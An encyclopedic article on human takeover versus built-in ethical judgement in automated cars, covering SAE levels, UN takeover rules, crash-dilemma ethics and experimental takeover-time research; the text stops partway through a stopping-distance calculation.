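# Human takeover and built-in ethical judgement in automated driving

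## What is a takeover, and when is a driving situation morally loaded?

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software in a car to do some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road for long stretches of a trip. Most cars with such a system still carry a person who can drive, and control passes between that person and the system. A takeover is the moment when the human driver resumes control. Engineers treat it mainly as a safety problem, because a person who has been reading or daydreaming needs time to grasp what the traffic is doing. It is also a moral problem, because occasionally a crash is about to harm someone and the car's movements in the next second or two determine who is harmed. Either the driver takes over and chooses, or the outcome follows from rules that engineers wrote into the software before the drive.

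### Who watches the road and who must act

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive), according to how a person and the system divide the driving. The levels apply to individual features rather than to whole cars, so one car may have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for takeovers.

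| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes | System | System | System |
| Who watches the road | Driver | System | System |
| Who must act when the system fails or reaches its limits | Driver, without waiting for a warning | Driver, usually after a takeover request | System |
| Role of the person behind the wheel | Driver | "Fallback-ready user" | Passenger |

The table lists the roles designers expect people to fill, but people do not always fill them. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to supervise constantly, and is still the driver after they stop supervising. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, recount the fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when the car's Level 2 Autopilot was steering. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37-minute journey. Neither the automatic brake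 nor the driver reacted to a lorry trailer crossing the road.

At Level 3 the driver may look away but must stay receptive, which demands less than watching. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which a person can hear without watching it. The system must detect when it is about to leave its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for, and alert the driver to take over. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures and limits, and the people on board don't need to do anything.

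SAE International counts the response to sudden, safety-critical events as part of a Level 3 system's normal operation. The system issues takeover requests for breakdowns and when it reaches the limits of its design domain, and it should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a Level 3 system is therefore expected to respond without calling the driver. Asking the driver to decide such a case would be a new use of the takeover request.

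### Takeovers and the minimal risk manoeuvre

A takeover at the system's request starts with a signal, which United Nations rules call a transition demand. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules for this signal. It covers automated lane keeping, the motorway form of Level 3, at speeds up to 130 km/h. The signal must be visible and must also sound or vibrate, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. Any film or game on the car's own displays stops as soon as the signal begins, but the system keeps driving throughout.

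A takeover on the driver's initiative needs no signal. The driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal because something looks wrong, or because he or she would rather drive. Banks and colleagues distinguish automated cars from autonomous ones by the human's freedom to disengage the system at will. At Level 3, the driver also has to act unprompted when a failure is obvious, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side.

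The driver's freedom to take over is more limited at higher levels of automation. Level 2 and Level 3 systems disengage at once when the driver asks. A Level 4 system may delay the change, and its makers may rule out human takeover during a failure if they think it would raise the risk of a crash. Even at Level 3, the United Nations rules contain an exception that bears directly on moral choices, under which a driver who grabs the wheel at the last moment may not get full control. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time. But its detailed provisions allow the system to delay its own deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger of collision has passed, and to weaken or suppress a driver's input if that input is about to cause a collision.

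If nobody answers a takeover request, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe state, usually a stop. SAE International's definitions guarantee this only from Level 4 upwards, since a Level 3 system may manage it where there is a clear hard shoulder but not elsewhere. The United Nations regulation is stricter and requires the manoeuvre of every system it covers. Except after a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin no sooner than ten seconds after the request, and the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At a steady 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 96 to stop at that rate. The manoeuvre suits a driver who has fallen asleep but is far too slow for an obstacle close ahead. For that, the regulation has a separate emergency manoeuvre, which the system carries out itself, braking at full force if necessary.

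### The running case: an unavoidable-harm dilemma

A driving situation is morally loaded when the choice of manoeuvre distributes harm or risk among people. In the most extreme case, the unavoidable-harm dilemma, every available manoeuvre is likely to hurt someone.

A car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. Several people step into its lane 40 metres ahead. A cyclist is riding in the next lane, in the only space into which the car could swerve. Full braking slows the car at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

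27.8² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 48 metres

That is eight metres too long. Even if the brakes reach full force the instant the people appear, the car is still moving when it gets to them, at a speed of

√(27.8² − 2 × 8 × 40) ≈ 11.5 metres per second,

or about 41 km/h. With no braking it arrives in 1.4 seconds at full speed, and experiments that Banks and colleagues review put the warning a driver needs for a safe takeover at seven or eight seconds. Steering into the next lane spares the people on foot and strikes the cyclist.

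The dilemma depends heavily on the numbers chosen. At 90 km/h, full braking would stop the car in 39 metres and no choice would be needed. The example also assumes that the system has exact information about where everyone is and what will happen to them, whereas a real car works from uncertain sensor readings. Systems under UN Regulation No. 157 may run only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A Level 3 car of that type could face the situation in the example only if people were where the law forbids them to be, such as on foot beside a broken-down van, with a cyclist who had strayed onto the motorway. On an ordinary country road, the car would be at Level 2, or at Level 4 if its makers had designed it for such roads.

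Some philosophers think cases like this get too much attention. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that automated cars will hardly ever face so stark a choice between lives. The criticism is a fair guide to how much effort the dilemma deserves, but engineers cannot avoid answering it, because programming a car to always brake and stay in its lane is already an answer.

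### Near-crashes and everyday ambiguity

Much more often, no one has to be hurt, but someone has to bear a risk. Suppose a load falls from a lorry on a motorway. The car behind cannot stop in time, but it can swerve into the next lane, where another car is coming up fast. Even if no one is injured, the driver of the approaching car has to brake hard for a danger that was not his, and he would have been the one hurt if he had reacted too slowly. In this near-crash, the swerve shifts risk from one person to another.

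Suryana and colleagues describe the safety-critical scenarios in United Nations guidelines, such as a car cutting in or a leading car braking, as ethically straightforward, since everyone gains when the automated car reacts well. This holds when the best reaction is to brake, but not when the best reaction for the people in one lane makes things worse for those in another. UN Regulation No. 157 already has rules for such conflicts. A system may cross a lane marking to avoid a collision only if doing so is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for everyone else. It must not hit another road user in its path or force a vehicle in the other lane into braking that its driver cannot manage. For ordinary lane changes, United Nations rules say the approaching vehicle must not have to slow by more than 3.0 m/s², unless a more specific traffic rule applies. The limit rises to 3.7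 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Setting these limits meant deciding how much inconvenience and danger one motorist may impose on another.

Everyday ambiguous cases involve less danger but more kinds of consideration. Suryana and colleagues presented one such case to 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time at its present speed. It comes up behind a cyclist riding at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and there is no legal place to pass in sight. The car can stay behind the cyclist and make the passenger late, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lines, which gives the cyclist room but breaks the law.

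The specialists consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the law, accepting that a car might depart from a rule when strict obedience would defeat its purposes. They also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. The researchers found most of the group through their own professional contacts and referrals, so the answers are better evidence of which reasons are relevant than of what the public would accept. For takeovers, this case differs from the running case because the car can follow the cyclist for as long as necessary, which leaves plenty of time to ask a person.

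### The two answers

One way to handle a morally loaded situation is to make takeover the default, so that the system signals the driver, who then decides what to do. The other is built-in judgement, where the control system uses rules, weights or constraints fixed before the drive to rank manoeuvres that put people at risk.

Human takeover and built-in judgement overlap. In the running case, the car travels 28 metres for every second it waits for the driver without slowing, and the software has to do something during that second. If it brakes in its lane, engineers chose that response in advance, and the choice already favours the cyclist over the people ahead. A takeover policy therefore needs some built-in judgement for the time before the driver acts. Conversely, a car with elaborate built-in rules may still have a steering wheel and a person within reach of it. A design could also combine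 the two approaches. The software could brake at once and leave the steering to the driver, or it could handle emergencies itself and refer slower questions, such as the cyclist and the double yellow lines, to a person.

### Which cars raise the question in late 2026

The choice between human takeover and built-in ethical judgement seems most open at Level 3, because the system drives but a person is on call. Very few Level 3 cars are on sale. In 2026, S&P Global, which sells car market forecasts, reported that the early makers were retreating. BMW was discontinuing its Personal Pilot with that year's facelift of the 7 Series, after its head of development said in March that demand was too low for a profit. Mercedes-Benz had removed its Drive Pilot from cars in January in favour of a coming Level 2 system, and S&P Global expected the new versions of the S-Class and EQS to go without it. Stellantis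 had shelved its programme in 2025.

The reasons were mostly commercial. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later raised its system's limit to 95 km/h. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system is driving. S&P Global expects later Level 3 systems to be more viable, but to spread more slowly than advanced Level 2 systems.

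Those advanced Level 2 systems, known in the industry as Level 2+, offer much of the same comfort for less money. BMW's version allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. Under United Nations rules for such systems, the driver remains responsible. In the running example, a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching already and to act without any request. The car may also have automatic emergency braking, which SAE International leaves out of its levels because the braking intervenes only briefly.

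China has moved towards Level 3, though so far on a small scale, while Europe's makers have pulled back. China's industry ministry announced the country's first Level 3 permits on 15 December 2025, according to *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, a panel discussion published in the Chinese legal newspaper 法治日报 in November 2026. The permits cover two models in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. Level 2 is far more common. A ministry official said in July 2026 that 70.5% of new cars that year had it. Qi Ming, a lawyer for the carmaker Geely, told the panel that every system on sale to the public was still at Level 2 or below.

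Robotaxis are at Level 4 and cannot rely on human takeover. Waymo, for example, began driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020, and its passengers have no part in the driving. A remote assistant can still advise such a car, without driving it, when the car has time to wait. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops before an object too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In the running case, the car has only 1.4 seconds, so advice would come too late and the car would have only its built-in judgement.

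## Why leave the decision to the human driver?

In 2014, when automated cars were mostly prototypes, several carmakers insisted that a human driver would be there to take control if a crash threatened. Noah Goodall, a research scientist at a transport research centre in Virginia, reported their position in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014) and called it unrealistic. He published three papers that year on how automated cars ought to behave before a crash, and in them he answers much of the case for leaving ethical decisions to the driver.

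That case has four premises:

1. Only a person has the moral capacity to judge a particular emergency.
2. People are entitled to decide matters of their own life and death, and an occupant's life may be at stake.
3. Others can excuse a driver's split-second reaction, whereas a programmed choice is premeditated.
4. People object to machines making such choices.

On this view, the driver should take over by default in morally loaded situations. This is only possible if the driver can act before the crash.

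### Moral capacity

In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) define moral agency as the capacity to understand moral norms, act on them and take responsibility for the result. In their view, today's driving systems do not meet this definition. A system may obey a norm because engineers coded it, without understanding the norm or its social setting.

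In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall shows how following rules literally can go wrong. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Patrick Lin, a tree branch blocks the lane. The opposite lane is empty, so a sensible person would cross the double yellow line and drive round the branch. A car programmed to obey the law would wait until someone cleared the road. Goodall adds that a car programmed never to harm a human being might not brake before a collision, because braking would give its occupants whiplash.

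*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) rejects the assumption that a machine must simulate human moral reasoning, or things like consciousness and emotion, to behave acceptably. It argues that engineers should instead aim for decisions that match the moral expectations of users and society. That helps only if someone can state those expectations in advance, and Goodall doubts that anyone can state them completely. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), he finds no obvious way to encode human morals in software, because vehicles will keep meeting situations that the rules do not cover.

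The premise has some force, but drivers also need a chance to use their moral understanding. Goodall notes that just before a crash, people have very little time, a narrow field of view, and little experience of how their car handles at its limits. A computer that has been monitoring the road throughout can compare braking, swerving and combinations of the two. In the running case, a driver who looks up from a film has 1.4 seconds to see the people ahead, notice the cyclist alongside and judge between them, so moral understanding will have little influence on how the driver reacts.

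### The tunnel problem

A car is driving itself along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs out and falls in front of the entrance. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the person in the car. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, set out this tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He thought that who should choose mattered as much as the choice itself.

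Millar compares the problem to end-of-life decisions in medicine. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. Doctors who impose their own answer are being paternalistic. Engineers who fix the car's response in advance do something similar to the driver, which Millar calls "paternalism by design". A very old driver might always rather die than kill a child, and a committed animal lover might hit a wall even to avoid a deer. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) adds that the car acts as a proxy for whoever set its response, so keeping the driver out of the decision is paternalistic even if the engineers happen to choose what the driver would have chosen.

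This argument depends on the problem having no correct answer that engineers could apply. In the poll reported in Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die*, about 48% of readers called the question easy, 28% moderately difficult and 24% difficult. But the readers who found it easy disagreed about the answer. They made up 47% of those who wanted the car to go straight on and about 51% of those who wanted it to swerve. A poll of a robotics site's readers is weak evidence about drivers in general. Still, Millar should expect confident disagreement if the answer depends on personal conviction.

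The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp replied on the Practical Ethics blog that an override doesn't help when there is no time to react. He also thinks the tunnel problem may have a right answer that nobody knows yet. Millar rules some answers out, such as a car that swerves only to avoid males, and Crisp asks why personal convictions should count only within a certain range. Not knowing the right answer could still be a reason to let individuals choose. But Crisp suggests that engineers could build in a rule that the car sacrifices its user. Few people would say that a driver does wrong by giving up her own life for the child's, while some would say that driving on is an unjust killing, so sacrificing the user carries the smaller risk of doing wrong. One reader objected that people approve of the sacrifice because the driver chooses it and that few would approve of a forced one, which supports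 Millar's position.

Another reader raised a stronger objection to Millar's argument. A patient who refuses chemotherapy is deciding about her own body, whereas the driver in the tunnel problem is also deciding what happens to a child. The reader offered a closer analogy, in which two patients are waiting for the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Millar's argument fits the running case even less well. The people on foot and the cyclist are in far more danger than anyone inside the car, so a driver's right to decide about his own death does not settle which of them the car should hit.

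Millar does not ask for a takeover either. He concedes that designers cannot consult the driver about every unavoidable crash, and wants them to do so only when the matter is serious enough, as doctors do with consent. If users state their preferences before the drive, through some kind of ethics setting, the software still drives in the emergency.

### Excuses and premeditation

Most people would forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) cite earlier writers who contrast human drivers with software. Nobody expects a person to respond perfectly in a split second, but a control system may be able to estimate the outcomes of several manoeuvres within milliseconds, and its designers can draw on a large body of research, debate and legislation. Kallioinen and colleagues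 also note that the German government's ethics commission opposed a standardised procedure for such dilemmas.

A programmer decides how an automated car will crash months or years ahead, which Goodall calls a major disadvantage of these cars. In an example he adapts from Gary Marcus, a bus veers into the path of an automated car on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no one else. It can hit the bus head-on, with moderate harm to both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back and causes a worse one if it doesn't. A human driver would react by instinct, but a programmer has to decide in advance how much danger to the people in the bus is acceptable to protect those in the car.

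In his paper on the duty to act, Goodall counts the same fact as an advantage, because people who decide ahead of time can think carefully. The premise about excuses also confuses blame with harm, since an excuse affects whether anyone should blame the driver but not how badly the cyclist he hit is injured. If engineers can foresee that a planned response would injure fewer people than a startled driver would, but hand control to the driver anyway so that the harm will be excusable, they have chosen the worse outcome in advance.

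A human driver would never have faced some of these choices. Goodall imagines an automated car that has stopped before a pedestrian crossing while a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). A person in the front car would probably not notice. The automated car can detect the approaching car and move into the next lane, but the distracted driver may then hit a pedestrian on the crossing. If the automated car stays where it is, it absorbs the impact, which is far less dangerous for someone in a modern car than for someone on foot. The programmers have to decide whether the car moves, and their decision can't be excused as a split-second human reaction.

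### What people say they want

Dong and colleagues tested attitudes in two online experiments in China. Each participant read about one decision-maker, either an experienced driver called Mr Y or an automated system called X, described as equally skilled. In the scenario, the decision-maker's car has been rammed from behind by an out-of-control car, and full braking cannot slow it enough. In the first experiment, with 254 people, the car hits two pedestrians if it stays in its lane and one if it swerves. In the second, with 269 people, swerving sends the car over a cliff and sacrifices the driver. Participants rated how permissible they found the decision-maker on a scale from 1 to 5, both before and after they learned the choice.

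| Mean permissibility (1 to 5) | Automated system | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, both ratings | 2.72 | 3.52 |
| Experiment 2, both ratings | 2.46 | 3.75 |
| Experiment 2, before the outcome | 2.27 | 4.00 |
| Experiment 2, after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.50 |

The preference for the human was large. In the first experiment, a driver who hit two people was rated 3.03 on average, slightly higher than a system that hit only one (2.94). In the second, the gap between human and system halved once participants knew what had happened, from 1.73 points to 0.85. The rating of a driver who saved himself at the cost of two pedestrians fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while that of a system that saved the driver rose from 2.24 to 2.77. Dong and colleagues write at one point that saving the driver improved the human's rating, but it fell according to their averages. Participants seem to have trusted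 Mr Y at first partly because they expected him to behave better than he did.

In the first study by Kallioinen and colleagues, 184 people in virtual reality watched a car veer one way and then the other, and judged which action was more acceptable. They watched from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and some saw a human driver while others saw a self-driving car. The choices set children against adults, people on the pavement against people on the road, and the car's occupants against pedestrians. The type of driver had no statistically significant effect on any of these judgements, but the participants were spread over eight conditions, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

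In the second study, 368 people watched short animations online. The car could stay on course and endanger between one and four pedestrians, or swerve and endanger one person. Participants again judged human drivers and self-driving cars in broadly similar ways, and where their judgements differed, they wanted the self-driving car to do more to minimise harm. When the swerve endangered the occupant, observers found it clearly more acceptable than staying on course once there were two pedestrians in the way of a self-driving car, but only once there were four for a human driver.

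These results are compatible, because Dong and colleagues measured views on who may decide, while Kallioinen and colleagues measured views on what the decision should be. People can dislike a machine making the choice and still want it to make the same choice as a person, or a more protective one. This weakens the fourth premise as an argument for takeover, since built-in judgement could produce the behaviour people say they want.

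Neither study tested a takeover. Mr Y is a seasoned driver who is already braking as hard as he can, whereas a driver taking over from the system may have been reading a moment earlier. The participants in China, who were about 25 on average, never had to choose between him and the system. Carmakers should expect distrust based on their answers, which is a good reason to consult the public and explain how the software works, but the answers do not show that the distrust is justified. Goodall cites surveys in which people valued older pedestrians' lives less. A car that acted on those answers would breach the ban on age discrimination in the code of ethics of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body. Kallioinen and colleagues likewise stress that responses to simplified dilemmas should not be the basis for legal or ethical regulations.

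### A rule to hand over is a programmed choice

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* lists nine criticisms of research on the ethics of automated cars. One is that at Levels 2 and 3 "a human will always be available to take control", so the driver is responsible for ethical decisions. Goodall replies that American highway design allows drivers 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, while the car radar of the time had a range of about 9 seconds. The design figures are at the high end because they are for complex situations such as the approach to a toll booth. But when an emergency leaves less time than the driver needs, the car keeps control and, in Goodall's words, will "by default be responsible for ethical decision making".

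Besides the shortage of time, another objection is that what the software does while it waits for the driver determines most of the outcome in the running case. If the system sounds the takeover request and holds its speed, and the driver brakes fully after one second, only 12 metres are left and the car reaches the people on foot at about 86 km/h. If the system brakes at once, the car reaches them at 41 km/h, after 2.0 seconds rather than 1.4. This gives the driver about half a second more to steer, but few drivers could use it, so the people ahead are struck and the cyclist is spared. The engineers can work this out before they sell the car, so by writing the handover rule, they choose who is likely to be hurt.

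A defender of takeover could reply that choosing who makes the decision is different from choosing who is hurt, just as a legislature that leaves verdicts to juries has not convicted anyone. This is fair when the driver could go either way, because the rule then leaves the result open, but in the running case the rule mostly does not leave it open.

Calling the driver earlier would help only if the system could recognise the dilemma earlier. Goodall argues that no algorithm can predict with certainty what other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists will do six seconds ahead. A cautious system would raise false alarms. He describes the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stationary queue at speed and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. In one study of ordinary driving, the sensor data for this manoeuvre often looked the same as the data for a near-crash, and researchers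 had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm. If a car issued a takeover request every time, its driver might learn to ignore the requests.

### When there are minutes to decide

The argument for leaving the decision to the driver seems stronger when nobody has to act within seconds. In a case that Suryana and colleagues put to specialists, a passenger stuck behind a cyclist at a double line has time to look, think and answer. Many ordinary driving decisions also allow time to think. Goodall counts both speeding and crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room as ethical choices. Choosing a route can be an ethical choice too, if the quicker road passes a school as the children are leaving.

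A driver with minutes to decide can use the moral capacity that an emergency leaves no time for. The driver also has a real claim to decide some of these things, such as whether to accept a bumpier ride or a late arrival. But a driver who had time to exercise judgement cannot plead that there was no time. Someone who has thought for two minutes and then chosen the road past the school has premeditated the risk as much as any programmer. The premises about drivers' moral capacity and their excuses are therefore in tension.

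An owner's choices also affect people outside the car. A reader of Crisp's post on Practical Ethics supposed that manufacturers found that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent almost all collisions between driverless cars and pedestrians or cyclists. Journeys would take 25% longer. Owners who switched the restriction off would be driving legally and could take as long as they wanted to decide, but they would be saving their own time at the expense of other people's safety, so an owner's wishes are a better guide to how hard the car should corner on an empty road than to how fast it should pass a cyclist.

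Even where the choice properly belongs to the owner, the manufacturer may still in effect make it, even if owners are asked. Goodall points out that people often stick with the default options in a retirement savings plan, and he expects something similar with cars. Most cars may therefore follow whatever moral rules come as standard.

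## Can a driver take over in time?

To answer a takeover request, a driver has to notice the signal, look up, grasp the scene, choose a manoeuvre, act and then steady the car. Researchers have timed most of these steps, but they define takeover time differently. Some measure it up to the moment the driver's hands are back on the wheel, others up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes on purpose. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the later point. Researchers usually count a driver as having acted once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel.

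The choice of measure matters because drivers return their hands to the wheel about equally fast in very different situations, so that time is a poor indicator of whether they are ready to make a decision. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also separates immediate responses from deliberate ones. Drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner, but drivers with little spare mental capacity were slow to take deliberate control.

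### From the signal to a steady car

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while the drivers did a visually demanding task on a screen. Then the car issued a takeover request just as the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in their lane. Half of the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. They could stop or move into the empty lane next to them.

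Lu's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (2020), reports further timings from this and other simulator experiments. It also includes laboratory measurements of how people come to understand the traffic around them.

| Step | Average or typical time | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s | Request |
| Hands touch the wheel | 1.5 s | Request |
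| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s (5 s budget), 3.1 s (7 s budget) | Request |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s (5 s budget), 3.7 s (7 s budget) | Request |
| Number of nearby cars is clear | About 7 s | Start of watching |
| Positions of those cars are clear | Up to 12 s | Start of watching |
| Relative speeds are clear | Still improving at 20 s | Start of watching |
| Control of the car is fully stable | Up to 20 or 40 s | Return to manual driving |

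A driver may therefore brake or swerve several seconds before knowing what else is on the road. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The lane was empty, but a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to a collision in either group. In the running case, a driver who swerves on reflex may hit a cyclist he has not seen.

Drivers with less time to take over reacted faster but drove worse. Some of those given 5 seconds came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. After the request, the average peak acceleration, sideways and lengthways combined, was 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds and 5.7 m/s² with 7. A comparison group driving by hand needed only 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² respectively to deal with the same crash, so the two extra seconds didn't make up for having looked away.

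The laboratory study in the thesis examined only one step of a takeover, grasping the scene. Lu and two co-authors showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars in view. The clips lasted from 1 to 20 seconds and were seen from a car travelling at 28 m/s, almost exactly the speed in the running case. After each clip, participants placed the cars on an overhead plan and marked each one as slower, faster or equally fast. Estimates of speed took longest to improve, because people have to find a car before they can follow its movement.

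These times may be too short for real takeovers. The participants came from an engineering university, were already looking at the screen, and had no film or e-mail to put aside. But they had to remember every car, whereas a driver can ignore most of the traffic behind. In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which ended with a car ahead slowing to a stop, and had to choose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and doing nothing. Even with 9 seconds to watch, they chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous scenes. When they had only one second, the hazard ahead kept them from checking the rear-view mirror.

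The danger also tends to grow briefly after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, mostly on North American roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the time until the two would meet at their current speeds) fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its minimum on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

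Some of this is unavoidable, since drivers step in because a gap is closing, and their braking then takes time to build up. But these were Level 2 drivers, who are supposed to be watching the road already. In the running case, the driver has only 1.4 seconds, which leaves almost no time for braking to take effect even if the driver reacts at once.

### Averages and slow drivers

Most of what researchers know about average takeover time comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies. Liang and colleagues summarise its data as 520 mean takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaging 2.72 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower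 when holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

Traffic also affects takeover time. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers without another task took over in 2.58 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Times in real cars can be shorter. Four manufacturers reported a total of 1,143 takeovers, and their average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The review cites this gap as a reason to be careful when applying simulator results to the road.

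Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that the meta-analysis used mean takeover times, so some individuals could have needed far longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. They also note that it measured how quickly people took over but not how well they did so.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) examined planned, non-emergency handovers, such as when leaving a motorway. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system, and those reading took over more slowly and with more varied times. Wang and Zhou give the range of times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The University of Southampton, announcing the results in *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), urged designers to consider the whole range as well as the average.

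The slowest of those drivers might have been able to react sooner. According to Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, drivers without time pressure typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure. A driver who finishes reading a paragraph before taking the wheel might take it sooner if the car were about to hit someone. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

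Most experiments err in the opposite direction, because their participants know that a request is coming. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded an average reaction time of 2.63 seconds among people who knew what they would have to do. To allow for surprise, they multiplied this by a correction factor of 1.35 from earlier work, which gave an estimate of 3.55 seconds. This is probably closer to what an unprepared driver needs.

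The time budget has to cover both the takeover and the manoeuvre that follows. The budgets recommended in the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they leave a buffer of 6.0 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Excluding one study's recommendation of 15 seconds lowers the average buffer to about 5.3 seconds. United Nations rules normally allow ten seconds before a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is within the recommended range, but some drivers in the Southampton experiment who were reading a newspaper or watching the system could have taken longer.

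Longer time budgets help only up to a point. Drivers use up some of the extra time by responding more slowly, and they may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then slowly get worse, but nobody has yet measured where the peak is. The researchers suggest that the car predict each driver's takeover time and set the budget to match. In the experiments they compare, no recommended budget for an ordinary takeover is shorter than 5 seconds.

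### When the car does not ask

All these times are measured from a takeover request. A car that has misread the road may never issue one, and the driver then has to notice the error unaided. *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (DEKRA, 2024) describes a closed-track test of this situation by the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden. The 49 participants believed they were in a Level 3 car, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering with a joystick, his hands hidden by a partition. Participants could read, answer e-mails or do whatever else they liked.

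After several uneventful laps, each participant received a takeover request, either with the explanation "sensor malfunction" or for no apparent reason. When the request was clear, people took 5.1 seconds on average to get their hands on the wheel, over three times as long as in the simulator experiment with BMW employees, although the two situations differed in urgency. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

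No participant took control safely and in time. Six took control slightly late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and only just kept it from leaving its own lane completely. Another 40 reacted too late or not at all. The published account gives no explanation of what happened with the remaining three. Participants had become more watchful after the earlier request, looking at the road and the controls about 44% of the time, up from 35%, but most still did not recognise the drift as dangerous, and it had little effect on their heart rate.

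The drift was gradual, which made it harder to notice than people stepping into the road, and a test track may have made participants feel safer than they would in traffic. An earlier experiment, TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), tested more varied errors. Its 36 participants rode in a car that ran a stop line, drifted across the road or swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there, all without a warning. Depending on the error, between 58% and 89% of takeovers failed among participants doing a task on a tablet, and between 24% and 61% failed among those who only had to watch.

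Handing moral choices to the driver depends on the car detecting that there is a choice to make. If its sensors miss a cyclist, it will not alert the driver to the danger. The driver is then a weak safeguard, especially at Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away from the road.

### How much time an unavoidable crash leaves

The time limit below is an original calculation, not a published finding. It starts from the stopping distance used in the running case, which is *v*²/(2*a*) for a car with speed *v* and constant deceleration *a*. Braking alone can't prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle if the obstacle's distance *d* is shorter than that:

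*d* < *v*²/(2*a*)

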